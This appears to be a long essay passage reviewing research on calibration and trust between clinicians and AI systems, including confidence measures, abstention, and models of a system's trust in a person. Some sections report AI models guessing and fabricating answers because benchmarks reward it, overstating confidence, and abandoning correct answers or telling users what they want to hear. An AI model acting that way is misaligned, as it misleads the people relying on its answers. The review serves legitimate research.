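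*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) is a study of people who overrate their performance. The researchers analysed data from 249 online participants, who answered multiple-choice questions about the logic of short arguments. For each question, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. The researchers set the AI to be right on four of every six questions. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

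| Self-estimate on first six questions | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. This may be true, but relying too little on AI could also have caused the overestimates, because participants estimated their performance after they had already taken or rejected its advice. The AI was usually more accurate than the participants, so rejecting its advice usually lowered their scores, and anyone who did not notice this was counted as overestimating themselves. The estimates also covered final answers, which the AI had influenced, so they do not measure self-trust alone.

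Half the participants then took a four-question tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 whose first estimate had been wrong, the average error in these estimates fell from 1.67 questions out of six to 1.14. The tutorial seemed to lower accuracy among people who had underestimated themselves, from 73 to 55 percent, and raise it among those who had overestimated themselves, from 46 to 51 percent, though the rise was not statistically significant. He et al. suggest that the underestimators learned they were better than they had thought and became too ready to dismiss the AI.

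Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. With only six questions, people who score above their own estimate will often have been lucky. Their scores would tend to fall next time, and unlucky people's scores to rise, with or without a tutorial. Errors in self-assessment would also tend to shrink, because the researchers had left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. Comparing everyone randomly assigned to the tutorial with everyone assigned to go without it avoids this problem. He and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups in performance or reliance on the last six questions.

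Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, asked for a confidence rating with each judgement instead of one estimate for a whole set of questions. To measure how well the ratings matched reality, they used the expected calibration error, which sorts judgements into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

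ECE = Σ (|B*ₘ*| / *N*) × |acc(B*ₘ*) − conf(B*ₘ*)|.

Here |B*ₘ*| is the number of judgements in group *m*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a dermatologist says she is 90 percent sure about 20 moles and gets 14 right, then says she is 60 percent sure about another 20 and gets 13 right. The gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points, so her error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5, or 12.5 points. A low error isn't enough to make her confidence useful. If she said "68 percent" about every mole and was right about 68 percent of them, her error would be zero, but she couldn't use her confidence to decide which moles to ask for help with.

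Ma and colleagues ran three studies. In the first, participants predicted people's incomes and made more errors when their confidence did not match their correctness, such as when they were confident but wrong. The second study compared three ways to improve calibration, without any AI advice. Participants either thought of reasons why the opposite answer might be right, treated each prediction as a bet, or got feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Considering the opposite answer and getting feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but participants found considering the opposite more demanding and liked it less than feedback.

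In the third study, the researchers calibrated some participants' confidence. These participants performed better with AI advice than the others did. They rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice just as often. This may be because overconfident people who learn to doubt themselves become more willing to take advice but no better at spotting when it is wrong.

### Judging oneself while using AI

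Working with an AI system makes it harder for a person to see which part of a good result is hers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people normally judge their competence partly by what they produce, and that AI assistance weakens this evidence because a novice can use it to produce work that looks like an expert's.

*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, October 2025) reports the main experiments on how accurately people judge their own performance when they use AI. Participants solved logical reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. The first study had 246 participants and the second had 452. About 500 of them used AI, according to the Finnish research institute HIIT in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. In the first study, people who used AI scored about 3 points above a baseline from earlier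 test-takers, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. The second study replicated these findings, although the same team ran both.

Without AI, the weakest performers on such tasks usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that it disappeared when people used AI. This could happen without weak reasoners becoming better judges of themselves. If everyone submits answers from the same AI system, their scores will be more alike, and a low score will be weaker evidence of a person's own ability. The findings suggest that when AI improves people's results, their judgement of those results does not automatically improve. They do not show that AI makes people more overconfident on average, since people tend to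 overestimate themselves on these tasks without AI too.

People may also underestimate how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use AI for 33 percent of a set of tasks but used it for 47 percent. On easy tasks, including sums such as 27 + 56, they predicted 20 percent and the actual rate was 38 percent. The experiment measured use, not competence, but someone who thinks she did most of the sums herself may well take credit for more of the right answers than she should.

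The most direct test of a person's own competence is to have them work without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an earlier study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it, and did not recognise the decline. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in people's ability to judge their own thinking when they routinely hand work to AI. However, the review pools very different kinds of research, and people who judge their own thinking poorly may be more inclined to hand work over in the first place.

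### What clinicians need in order to trust themselves

Training and long experience do not guarantee good calibration. Ma and colleagues cite research by Miller and colleagues in which clinicians' confidence was not a consistent guide to the accuracy of their decisions. A dermatologist needs to know how often she has been right about a certain kind of mole before she is justified in trusting her judgment of it, and she often doesn't learn this from ordinary practice.

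She learns from pathology reports how many of her alarms are false, but, as with the system's "benign" answers, she hears about the melanomas she misses only if those patients come back. She also sees too few rare cases to estimate her accuracy on them precisely. If she has been right about 12 of 20 moles under fingernails, her true accuracy on such moles could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent.

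Her record must also reflect her judgment without the AI system's help. If she looks at the system's answer before forming an opinion, the clinic's files will show how well the two of them did together, which won't help her decide what to do when they disagree. She would need to write down her diagnosis and her confidence before seeing the system's answer, at least for a sample of patients. The sample should be recent, since her skill may change as she leaves more work to the system.

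In *Computer Says*, an editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma propose designing AI systems to help people judge their own competence by supporting epistemic humility, which means acknowledging the limits of what one knows. A system might prompt a physician to justify her judgement, show her relevant recent research, or warn her that the patient's record lacks information she would need. Starke and colleagues argue that such features could help clinicians "calibrate appropriate epistemic self-trust" and resist overconfidence. They add that humility does not require experts to play down what they know, and that a system that sounds cautious when the evidence is strong can mislead as badly as one that sounds too certain. Their position is closer to Lackey's than to Zagzebski's, because they want the physician to keep deliberating and to treat a disagreement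 with the system as a sign of uncertainty on both sides.

The editorial is an ethical argument and does not test any system. The nearest evidence is probably from Ma and colleagues, who asked people to consider the opposite answer. This improved calibration but took extra effort, which doctors in a busy clinic may not tolerate for every patient. Unlike feedback, questions can make a doctor less sure without telling her whether she was right. That is useful if she is overconfident, but a dermatologist who underrates herself on fingernail moles needs to see that she has usually been right about them. A system that keeps asking her to justify herself could make her give up a correct diagnosis.

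## How an AI system judges its own reliability

An AI system has self-trust, in the sense used here, if it produces something that ought to rise and fall with its chance of being right. This may be a number, such as a 0.9 probability that a mole is benign, or a tendency to answer some questions and decline others, or to keep an answer when a user objects. Such self-trust is simpler than a dermatologist's because it doesn't require the system to feel confident. It is also easier to check in one respect, since a developer can run the system on thousands of stored photographs and compare its answers with the pathology results, while a dermatologist may never hear about the melanomas she missed.

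A language model might report 95 percent confidence in an answer and then drop that answer at the first objection. Testing whether its reported confidence is accurate therefore does not show how well it judges when to stand by an answer, or vice versa.

### Calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy that Ma and colleagues measured in people, is calculated the same way for machines. A system can have a calibration error of zero and still be no help with any particular case, like the dermatologist who said "68 percent" about every mole. Such a system lacks discrimination, the ability to give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as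 half. Random confidence scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Three hypothetical systems classify the same 1,000 moles and give the same answers, 800 of them right. They differ only in their confidence.

| System | Confidence on the 500 clearer moles (490 right) | Confidence on the 500 harder moles (310 right) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
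| B | 98% | 62% | 0 | 0.78 |
| C | 99% | 90% | 14.5 points | 0.78 |

Suppose the clinic's doctors have time to review half of the moles. With system A they can't tell which half to review, so the system will be wrong about roughly 20 percent of the moles they skip. With system B they can review the 500 low-confidence moles, and the system will be wrong about only 2 percent of the rest. System C would be equally useful for choosing which moles to review, because it ranks them in the same order. But a doctor who believed its 90 percent figure would be badly misled, because the system is right about only 62 percent of the moles given that figure.

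C's fault is easier to repair than A's. A developer who has C's past results can relabel its 90 percent confidence as 62 percent. Relabelling won't help A, because its confidence contains no information about which moles it has got wrong.

### Ways to estimate confidence

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Language models do this for the next piece of text, so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probability of each option. These probabilities are often too extreme. Temperature scaling makes them milder by dividing every score *x* by a constant τ:

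confidence in option *i* = exp(*xᵢ*/τ) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*xⱼ*/τ).

The developer picks the τ that gives the lowest calibration error on questions with known answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that the best value for the language model GPT-4o was 4.1 on factual questions with four options. If a system gives "benign" a score of 4 and "malignant" a score of 0, its unscaled confidence in "benign" is 98 percent, and a τ of 4.1 reduces it to 73 percent. After scaling, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 4.6 points and an AUROC of 0.90.

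With two options, scaling never changes which cases the system is more confident about, so it can improve C's numbers but doesn't help A. A value of τ that suits the clinic's old camera may also be wrong for a new one.

Another method is to ask a language model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing. But agreement does not show that a model is right. When they asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the right answer is 1.

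Users can also ask a model how confident it is. Many companies do not show users a model's probabilities, so its stated confidence may be the only estimate they can get from a single answer, but it seems to be a poor one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with scaled probabilities in four models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The scaled probabilities had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, while confidence stated in words had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65. Asked for a number from 0 to 100 on one of the question sets, Gemma 4 31B answered 100 more than 98 percent of the time.

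Kumaran argues that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. After each model had answered and rated its confidence, he showed it the answer again and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Confidence stated in words predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. For scaled probabilities, the difference was usually close to zero.

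That difference alone does not prove his claim. If stated confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model declined whenever the estimate fell below some cutoff, stated confidence would still predict declining better than it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the scaled probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's later choice, but predicted correctness barely better than chance. The gap between the two kinds of prediction also appeared in four reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering), including Kimi K2 and a preview of Gemini Flash 3.

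Stated confidence can also change with irrelevant features of a prompt. Xu, Wen and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that three older models changed their confidence in stereotyped ways when told to answer as an expert or a layman, or as a person of a particular race, gender or age. The models' confidence was also less sensitive to task difficulty than people's was.

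Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a small program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Kumaran, Daw and their co-authors found that output probabilities and stated confidence each capture only part of a model's internal information about confidence, so a probe might do better than either, depending on what it is trained to predict. In the Gemma models that Kumaran examined, the internal state just after an answer already indicated whether the model would later keep that answer, and reflected that choice more than correctness. A developer who trained a probe on the model's own choices would therefore probably get another measure of the model's commitment to its answers.

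Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that is likely to include the right one. Suppose the clinic has 99 moles with known diagnoses that were not in the system's training data, and wants sets that contain the right diagnosis at least 90 percent of the time. For each mole, the clinic records one minus the probability that the system gave to the true diagnosis, so a larger value means a larger error. It then sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that value is 0.70, the system should list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. A new mole with probabilities of 0.60 for a harmless mole, 0.35 for melanoma and 0.05 for a wart gets the set "harmless mole or melanoma", so the dermatologist knows that the system has not ruled out melanoma.

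The system's sets of possible diagnoses will contain the right one for 90 percent of moles even if its probabilities are badly calibrated, provided the new moles come from the same mix as the old ones. But that figure is an average over all cases. If nine-tenths of the moles are on the trunk and the rest are under fingernails, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 95 percent of the moles on the trunk and only 45 percent of those under fingernails, and still average 90 percent.

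### Self-confidence in parts

All these methods produce one estimate per answer, and the user cannot tell from a low estimate what is wrong. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) divides an autonomous system's self-confidence into five factors. Its example is a delivery vehicle that has to cross a road network within a time limit while evading a pursuer. The vehicle plans its route using both a model of how its actions affect the world and a solver that searches for a good plan.

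| Factor | Question | Example of a change that affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the user's intent | Has the system translated its instructions into the right goal? | Falls if the supervisor's instructions are hard to interpret |
| Model validity | Does its model match the real world? | Rises if the model represents time and space in finer detail |
| Solver quality | Is its planning method good enough for this task? | Rises if the solver can try out more possible plans |
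| Expected outcome | Is the plan likely to meet the user's standard? | Falls if the vehicle must make a detour or has less time |
| Past experience | How has it done on similar tasks? | Falls if it did badly on the same roads before |

The factors call for different remedies. If solver quality is low, the supervisor can give the vehicle more computing time. If the expected outcome is poor even with a good solver, the task itself is hard, and she may prefer to send the package another way. A classifier's probability may not account for the second factor. A system might give 0.99 for "benign" on a photograph from an unfamiliar camera, because it computes the probability as if the photograph were like those in its training data. A separate check on that assumption could warn the doctor that the probability may be unreliable.

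Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations for two of the five factors. To assess the expected outcome, the system simulates many runs of its plan and compares the results with the user's standard. For solver quality, an earlier paper, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), compares the rewards a solver earns in simulation with those predicted for a trusted, more thorough solver. In one test, the trusted solver looked eight steps ahead, while the solvers being assessed looked one or three steps ahead.

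The other factors are harder to compute. The system cannot easily measure how well its goal matches the user's intentions, because its only evidence of those intentions is the instructions it may have misinterpreted. The framework also suits planning systems best, because they have a separate model and solver to inspect, whereas a language model does not clearly separate the two.

### When to abstain

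A system can act on its confidence by declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Kumaran, Daw and their co-authors tested whether language models do something like this on their own. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options, then gave it the same questions with a fifth option for declining. The instructions said that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

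GPT-4o declined 56.6 percent of the questions. Its confidence from the first round was a far better predictor of which ones it declined than their difficulty or subject matter, and it was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77 percent. To test whether confidence caused this behaviour, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 questions it was confident about, then subtracted its average activity over 25 questions it was not confident about. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it worked on new questions lowered its rate of declining to 7.0 percent, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5 percent.

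This is good evidence that an internal state resembling confidence controls whether these models answer, but they did not use it very well. When GPT-4o could decline questions, 69.1 percent of its answers were right, compared with 63.7 percent when it had to answer everything. An AUROC of 0.90 suggests that it would have been right about nine times in ten if it had answered only the 43 percent of questions on which its scaled confidence was highest. In Gemma, cutting the share of questions answered from 93 to 33.5 percent raised accuracy on the answered questions only from 53.7 to 59.2 percent.

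So it may be safer to apply the threshold outside the model. A program can read the scaled probability and pass every mole that scores below 0.9 to a person, without relying on the model to decline. A developer can also train a system to choose which cases to hand over, which also requires estimating the person's reliability.

Another option is to tell the model what threshold to use, but how well this works can depend on the wording. The researchers told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a given percentage. With the wording they used for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases they tried, Gemma declined more than 80 percent of questions at a threshold of 100 percent.

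### Why models guess

Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, argue that developers have taught language models to guess. Some of a model's false statements originate in pretraining, when it learns to imitate a large body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has rarely seen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

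Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues think this has only partly succeeded because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

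They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.75, a mistake costs three points.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 30, and the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. Under the usual scoring, which gives one point for each correct answer and no penalty for mistakes, the second model scores 76 and the first scores 70. A target of 0.75 deducts 3 points for each mistake, so the second model loses 72 points for its 24 wrong guesses and scores 4, while the first still scores 70.

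The 2025 paper shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but it includes no experiment that trains a model under the new scoring to measure how much it would help. The benefit would also depend on discrimination. System A, which is 80 percent confident about everything, would answer every question at a confidence target of 0.75 and none at 0.9. System B would answer only the clearer half at either target and would get 98 percent of those questions right.

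*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. If these favour long and confident answers, they encourage fabrication regardless of the benchmarks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input, and concludes that, if the proof is correct, developers should aim to manage and disclose such errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

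These last two claims conflict less than they seem to. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. In practice, the trade-off is how many right answers a model withholds for each wrong one it avoids, which depends on how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Standing firm and giving way

Users often find that a language model defends a wrong answer in one conversation and abandons a right one in the next. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tried to explain how both could happen. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, using 2,000 questions that asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent. The advice agreed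 with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. Gemma then answered again, with its first answer visible in half the conditions and replaced with "xx" in the other half.

Gemma was much less likely to change its first answer when it could see that answer. When the advice disagreed, it switched 39.2 percent of the time if its first answer was visible and 85.0 percent if it was hidden. With blank advice, it never switched from a visible answer, and its confidence rose by about 21 percentage points more than it should have, given that it had no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. In a simpler task, Gemma usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its first one, so it was not just copying the answer it saw.

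The opposite fault was that Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement. Bayes' rule shows how much weight it should have had. If a system is 90 percent confident and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79.

When Gemma could not see its first answer, advice that disagreed with that answer lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as the rule required, while advice that agreed raised it about 1.1 times as far as required.

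With two options, a system should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching makes sense | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma often changed its answer when an adviser disagreed, even if the adviser was right only 50 percent of the time on two-option questions, no better than a coin toss. Some switches were random because the researchers sampled the answers with some variation, but this does not explain why disagreement had so much more effect than blank advice.

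When Gemma could see its first answer and the advice disagreed with it, the two faults partly cancelled out. Gemma was about 9 points overconfident on average, compared with 30 points underconfident when it could not see the answer. Hiding a system's first answer before asking it for a second opinion would therefore replace a smaller error with a larger one. If the system's confidence and the adviser's accuracy are available, a separate program could combine them with Bayes' rule.

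GPT-4o showed both faults too. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep an answer that was visible to it, though the researchers could not measure its confidence. These models have all been superseded, but other work has found related problems. *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It* (Neuroscience News) describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which four language models, unlike the human participants, did not lower their confidence after performing badly. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, 2026) examines overconfidence when clinical information is missing, and calls for models to be tested on how they handle uncertainty before hospitals use them.

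An AI system that agrees with a mistaken user may trust itself too little. Suppose a system is 90 percent confident, with good reason, that a mole is malignant, and a doctor who is right about 70 percent of such moles disagrees. If the system changes its answer to "benign", it has treated its own evidence as weaker than it is. The same problem can arise when a clinician gives a diagnostic system her opinion before it makes a diagnosis.

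A system might also say "benign" while its internal estimate of the probability of melanoma stayed at 90 percent. Its self-trust would be sound, and the fault would lie in training that rewards pleasing the user. Human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings could produce either fault. Measuring confidence before and after the objection can distinguish the two. Gemma's confidence fell in the latitude experiments, but the adviser was another language model with a stated accuracy, and an insistent person might have a different effect. Kumaran and colleagues also doubt that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, explains their results, because they would expect a sycophantic model to overweight agreement as well as disagreement.

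### What reaches the user

Good self-trust is of little use to the dermatologist if the system doesn't communicate it. Suppose a language model assigns the same probabilities as system B but writes "This mole appears benign" in the same assured tone whether the probability is 98 percent or 62 percent. The dermatologist can't tell the clearer half of the cases from the harder half, so for her the model is no better than system A.

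Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied this loss in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). In its announcement of the study, UC Irvine (2025) reports that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' outputs. Steyvers calls the mismatch between what models know and what people think they know the calibration gap. He also describes a discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. He suggests training models to give explanations that let users judge how uncertain an answer is.

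The words a model uses to express confidence would have to be based on the right estimate. If Kumaran is right, when a model writes "I'm fairly sure" whenever its stated confidence is high, the phrase may reflect only its readiness to commit to an answer. Developers who can read the model's probabilities would do better to scale those and choose the wording to match.

Testing an AI system's report of its own confidence also requires checking what users do with it. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, use the term "assurance" for anything about an AI system that raises or lowers a user's trust, including such a report. They recommend judging assurances by how people then use the system, and cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised people's reported trust without a matching change in their behaviour. For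 example, if a dermatologist reads "62 percent" and sends the patient home as quickly as she would at 98 percent, the report has not helped the patient, even though she understood it.

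## How an AI system decides how far to trust a person

If an AI system labels a mole benign with a well-founded confidence of 85 percent and the dermatologist thinks it is malignant, the system must decide whether to keep its label, ask her to look again or consult a second doctor. To decide, it needs both its own confidence and artificial trust, which here is an estimate of how often she is right about moles like this one.

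Many programs that model trust do not model an AI system's trust in a person. Tielman and colleagues distinguish this artificial trust from computational trust, which covers any formal model of trust built into an algorithm. A program that predicts how far the dermatologist trusts the system is an example of computational trust, but it models her trust in the system rather than the system's trust in her.

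### From software agents to human teammates

In work on multi-agent systems, Falcone and Castelfranchi built one program's trust in another from three beliefs. *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023) takes these beliefs as its starting point for trust in people. The competence belief is that the trustee has the abilities the task needs. The willingness belief is that the trustee will actually do the task in the present circumstances. The dependence belief is about how much the trustor needs this trustee to get the task done.

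An AI system that tracks a person's competence and willingness separately avoids the common mistake of treating unanswered requests as wrong answers. Suppose the system has asked a dermatologist for ten second opinions, and she answered six, all correctly. If it counts the four unanswered requests as failures, it will estimate that she is right 60 percent of the time, when in fact she is good at the task but often busy. The system should ask her when her schedule is light, and it has no reason to discount the opinions she gives.

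In a team, people and AI systems depend on each other. Centeio Jorge and her co-authors describe an AI that helps a person because the person is in a risky situation and needs the AI to get out of it. As of 2023, they knew of no work that had implemented and tested these three beliefs between AI systems and people.

Two years earlier, Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman had proposed a formal account of trust for such teams. It treats artificial trust as a belief about a human teammate's trustworthiness, which is appropriate when it meets the condition stated earlier:

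T(AI, person) = TW(person).

### Learning from a record

The equation sets a target, and the system still needs a way to reach it. The simplest way is to count the person's successes and failures. Before the system has any record of the dermatologist, it can treat every value of her reliability *x* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *s* right diagnoses and *f* wrong ones, Bayes' rule weights each value in proportion to *xˢ*(1 − *x*)*ᶠ*. The average of the resulting distribution is

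expected reliability = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

With eight right and two wrong, this gives 9/12, or 75 percent. The estimate is a little below the 80 percent she scored because ten cases do not fully outweigh the prior, whose average is one half. Her true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 94 percent. If she had been right 80 times and wrong 20 times, the estimate would be 79 percent and the plausible range about 71 to 87 percent. A system that stores only the average cannot distinguish a doctor with ten cases from one with a hundred, so it should store the counts.

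The average can also hide differences between tasks. Suppose all eight of her successes were on the trunk and both failures were under fingernails. Separate estimates would be 9/10, or 0.90, for the trunk and 1/4, or 0.25, for nails. A system that used 0.75 for both would override her too readily on the trunk and defer to her far too readily on nails. But the more finely the system divides the cases, the less evidence it has about each kind. The estimate for nails comes from only two cases, and its plausible range runs from about 1 to 71 percent.

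People carry trust over from one task to another. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) reports that when people watch a robot do one task, their trust in it for a different task depends on how the robot performed and on how similar and difficult the tasks seem. An AI system could carry over its trust in a person in a similar way if it could describe what each task requires.

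### Matching capabilities to requirements

Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, describe tasks and people on the same scales. Each scale runs from 0 to 1 and stands for one capability, such as eyesight or a particular skill. A task requires a minimum level *r* of the capability, and a person has some level *c*, which the trustor does not know exactly. Trust is the probability that the person will succeed at the task, averaged over everything the trustor considers possible about the person's capability:

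trust = ∫ P(success | *c*) × bel(*c*) d*c*,

where bel(*c*) is the trustor's current belief, a probability distribution over *c*. The chance of success for a given capability follows an S-shaped curve:

P(success | *c*) = [1 / (1 + exp(β(*r* − *c*)))]^ζ.

The positive constants β and ζ set the steepness and shape of the curve. If a task needs several capabilities, the model assumes they are independent and multiplies the corresponding probabilities. The scales can include honesty, benevolence or integrity. Azevedo-Sa and his co-authors think a machine needs to consider these traits to judge a person, although most earlier models considered only performance.

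When the trustor is a machine, they make β very large, so that the person succeeds if her capability exceeds the requirement *r* and fails if it falls short. The machine's belief about each capability is a uniform distribution between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit *u*, which start at 0 and 1. Trust is then 1 if *r* is below ℓ, 0 if it is above *u*, and (*u* − *r*)/(*u* − ℓ) in between.

The limits move after each observed task:

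- If the person succeeds at a task with a requirement between the limits, ℓ rises to that requirement. If the requirement was above *u*, then *u* rises to it.
- If she fails at a task with a requirement between the limits, *u* falls to that requirement. If the requirement was below ℓ, then ℓ falls to it.
- Success at a task easier than ℓ, or failure at one harder than *u*, changes nothing.

Suppose only one skill matters, and an ordinary mole on the trunk requires a level of 0.4 while a mole under a fingernail requires 0.8.

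| What the system observes | Belief about her skill | Trust on a trunk mole | Trust on a nail mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| She is right about a case requiring 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| She is wrong about a case requiring 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| She is wrong about a case requiring 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Unlike separate counts, this method lets the system adjust its trust in her on nail moles without having seen her diagnose one. Its trust in her on these moles changes three times.

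The rule is crude in other ways. One success at 0.5 makes the system certain that she will succeed at 0.4, whereas counting would put her reliability at 2/3 after one success. The limits also don't reflect how often she succeeded, so one slip on an easy case has the same effect after a thousand successes as after one. If a task needs both skill and honesty and she fails, the rule can lower the upper limit for both, because the failure does not show which was lacking. The rule also depends on someone deciding that a nail mole requires 0.8.

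The evidence for the model is stronger for people's trust than for machines' trust. In an online experiment with 284 participants, it predicted better than existing models how people's trust in a robot carries over from one task to another. The evidence that a robot can use the model to judge people comes from simulations.

### Giving each task to the right party

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues considered a person and a robot who face a series of tasks, each of which only one of them can carry out. In 2022, Ali, Azevedo-Sa, Tilbury and Robert applied artificial trust to dividing such tasks between people and robots with different abilities. Tielman and colleagues cite their paper as an example of how a system could use artificial trust.

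A simple rule of this kind assigns each task to whoever offers the higher net expected value. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points and each case the dermatologist takes uses 1 point's worth of her time. For moles on the trunk, the system is right 95 percent of the time and she is right 90 percent, so the system is worth 9.5 points and she is worth 9 − 1, or 8. For moles under fingernails, the system is right 60 percent of the time and she is right 80 percent, so the system is worth 6 points and she is worth 8 − 1, or 7. The rule therefore assigns trunk moles to the system and nail moles to her.

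A rule that compared only each party's average accuracy would assign some cases to the wrong party. If nine in ten cases are on the trunk, the system's average is 91.5 percent and hers is 89 percent, so the system would keep every case, including the nail moles she reads better.

The division of tasks also determines what the system can learn. If she never receives trunk moles, her record on them stays as it was when the rule first assigned them to the system, even if she has since become better than the system. Lee and See described the same problem for a person who distrusts automation too much to use it. A clinic could avoid this problem by sending her a few trunk moles chosen at random.

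### What the system can observe

These models assume that the system observes whether the person succeeded. Centeio Jorge and her co-authors are more cautious, and distinguish a person's *krypta*, the hidden characteristics that make her trustworthy, from her *manifesta*, the visible behaviour from which others infer them. They built an online supermarket to find out which behaviour is informative. Two artificial agents asked a participant to fetch products, and the participant chose which agent to help, and could then complete the task, lie about it or give up. Even in this simple setting, the same act can have several explanations. For example, someone who gives up may be unable to find the product, or may not care whether the agent gets it.

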